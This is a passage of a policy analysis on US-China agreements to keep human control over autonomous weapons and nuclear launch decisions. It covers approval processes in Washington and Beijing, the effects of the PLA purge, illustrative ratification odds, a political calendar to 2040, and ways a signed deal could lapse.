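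Congress now gets less routine information about military contacts with China than it used to. The original law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Military-to-military contacts and comparable activities* (2006), required the secretary of defense to certify each year whether any contact had broken the rules, and to report what Chinese participants had asked. The current text has neither requirement. Dropping them reduced paperwork but also removed a regular way to reassure sceptics that talks with the PLA were not giving secrets away.

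### Xi, the generals and the legislature

China's foreign ministry can negotiate with Washington but cannot give the PLA orders. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, is president of China and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The commission's chairman has the final say, so Xi could approve the leaders' memorandum himself after the ministry and the commission's staff had commented on it. Other Party leaders might discuss the text, but they are unlikely to overrule him.

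The binding ban would also need approval from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has the power under China's constitution to approve treaties and "important agreements". The committee has more than 150 members, usually meets every two months, and acts for the full legislature between its yearly sessions. Its members do not defy the Party leadership, so a treaty that Xi wanted would pass.

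The leadership can also use the committee to stall a treaty it does not want to ratify. China signed the comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in September 1996 and has still not ratified it. The United States signed on the same day, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A ban on autonomous weapons could also go unratified, with Beijing waiting for the Senate to act and senators citing China's delay as a reason not to approve it.

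Xi's purge of the PLA has changed who would handle a negotiation. On 28 August 2026 China removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the state commission, leaving two active members of the original seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). One is Xi, and the other appears to be Zhang Shengmin, who used to run the military's anti-corruption body and whom the Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) names as vice chairman. The defence minister, who meets American defence secretaries, therefore has no seat on the commission.

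The losses extend well below the commission. Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (2026) reports that six generals lost their seats in the national legislature in June. Acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

The purge may help the leaders' memorandum a little, because few senior officers are left who could object, but it probably makes detailed talks harder. An acting commander has little authority to accept a new procedure, and an officer whose colleagues are under investigation has good reason not to tell Americans how PLA software works. The purge also removes personal contacts such as Liu, the general who spoke by video with his American counterpart in December 2023. Routine meetings have continued, however.

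### Where each draft could stop

| Stage | Leaders' memorandum on human control | Binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The Pentagon or the PLA objects to the meaning of "major" | Either military objects to the definition, or they can't agree on inspections |
| American approval | The president | The president, then two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress |
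| Chinese approval | Xi | Xi, then the Standing Committee |
| Start | On signature | After both sides complete their approvals |
| Most likely place to stop | Before signature, in a dispute over Taiwan or trade | During drafting, or in the Senate |

Suppose negotiators have a 20 percent chance of finishing a text of the ban, and the presidents sign half of the texts that reach them. The chance of a signature is then 10 percent. If the Senate approves 40 percent of the signed texts and China ratifies 90 percent of those, the chance that the ban takes effect is 3.6 percent.

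The Senate can also affect the forecast before it votes, because a president who expects to lose the vote may not sign. The most likely result is a weaker text that doesn't need Senate approval but would still count as an agreement.

### The calendar to 2040

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New US Congress | Some of the senators who would vote on a treaty change |
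| Autumn 2027 | 21st Communist Party congress | Xi may begin a fourth term as leader, and the Party fills the military commission |
| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | The result could calm or sharpen the main dispute |
| March 2028 | New National People's Congress | It chooses state leaders and a new Standing Committee |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | Trump cannot run again and leaves office in January 2029 |
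| Autumn 2032 | Party congress and US presidential election | Both leaderships are busy at home in the same months |
| 2035 | Target date for PLA modernisation | Beijing may feel more secure, or less in need of a deal |
| November 2036 | US presidential election | A new or re-elected president reviews policy in 2037 |
| Autumn 2037 | Party congress | Xi would be 84 |
| November 2040 | US presidential election | The forecast period ends weeks later |

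There are two good periods for negotiation before the end of 2030. The first runs from now until mid-2028, when the American presidential campaign takes priority, and is interrupted by the Chinese Communist Party congress. The second probably starts in late 2029, once a new president has appointed officials and reviewed China policy, which leaves a little over a year for talks.

Either period is long enough to negotiate a memorandum. A president can even sign one after losing an election or while preparing to retire, as Biden showed when he made his pledge with Xi in Lima eleven days after the 2024 election. A binding ban would be very hard to complete in either period, because past arms control agreements took about four years from proposal to signature. Talks that began in 2027 would probably end under a different American president. After signature, New START took another eight months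 to get through the Senate.

By 2040 the United States will have had at least two presidents after Trump, barring a change to its term limits. Xi would be 87, so China will probably have a new leader too. Xi's successor might want a fresh start with Washington, but might also need the generals' support in the first few years and so avoid asking them for concessions.

### How a signed deal could end

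The Senate's consent does not guarantee that a treaty will last. Treaties usually include terms for withdrawal, and American arms control treaties have often required six months' notice. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that the president alone controls withdrawal and that Congress may not interfere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. Congress has since passed a law intended to stop a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally. It could add a similar condition when approving a ban with China, but a president might ignore it and leave the courts to decide.

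China's constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to approve and end treaties, but in practice Xi or his successor would decide. Making the ban a treaty would therefore protect it mainly by requiring each government to give notice before withdrawing, so that the other has time to respond.

The leaders' memorandum could lapse without either government announcing a withdrawal. A new president might never mention it. The official who ran the yearly meeting might leave and not be replaced, as happened with the Geneva channel in January 2025. The Pentagon might then revise its directive on autonomous weapons without checking the new wording against the memorandum.

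Some of the features that make the memorandum easy to sign also make it easy to abandon. Because it needs no vote and no budget, no senators have defended it in public and no office depends on it. Neither side has to scrap a weapon, so a commander could return to the old practice with a single order, whereas a country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to rebuild them.

But a government also has little reason to abandon a promise that requires little of it. The nuclear half of the memorandum could last for decades, because both leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. The half on major military actions would be more likely to break down, especially in the first hours of a war over Taiwan.

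An agreement that is easier to reach may still be more likely to be in effect at the end of 2040, even if it is less durable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a memorandum has a 30 percent chance of being signed at the end of 2028 and then a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year. Once signed, it would have about a 28 percent chance of lasting to the end of 2040, but the chance from today would be only 8 percent. Suppose also that a binding ban has a 5 percent chance of taking effect at the end of 2028 and then a 4 percent chance of ending each year. Once in force, it would have a 61 percent chance of lasting to the end of 2040, but the chance from today would be only 3 percent. In this example, the ban's greater durability doesn't make up for the difficulty of getting it.

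The memorandum could be harder to neglect if it fixed the month of a yearly meeting, named the offices responsible and required notice before either side left. American law already requires a detailed assessment of how well other countries keep their arms control "agreements or commitments" with the United States, according to the text on GovInfo. If the State Department treated the memorandum as such a commitment, it would have to keep assessing China's compliance. This might also help prevent neglect, though the assessments could give critics reasons to argue for leaving.

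Domestic rules would further protect the memorandum. Xi could order the PLA to adopt a regulation on human approval, and Congress could pass the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions. The next president could abandon the memorandum immediately but would need Congress to repeal the law.
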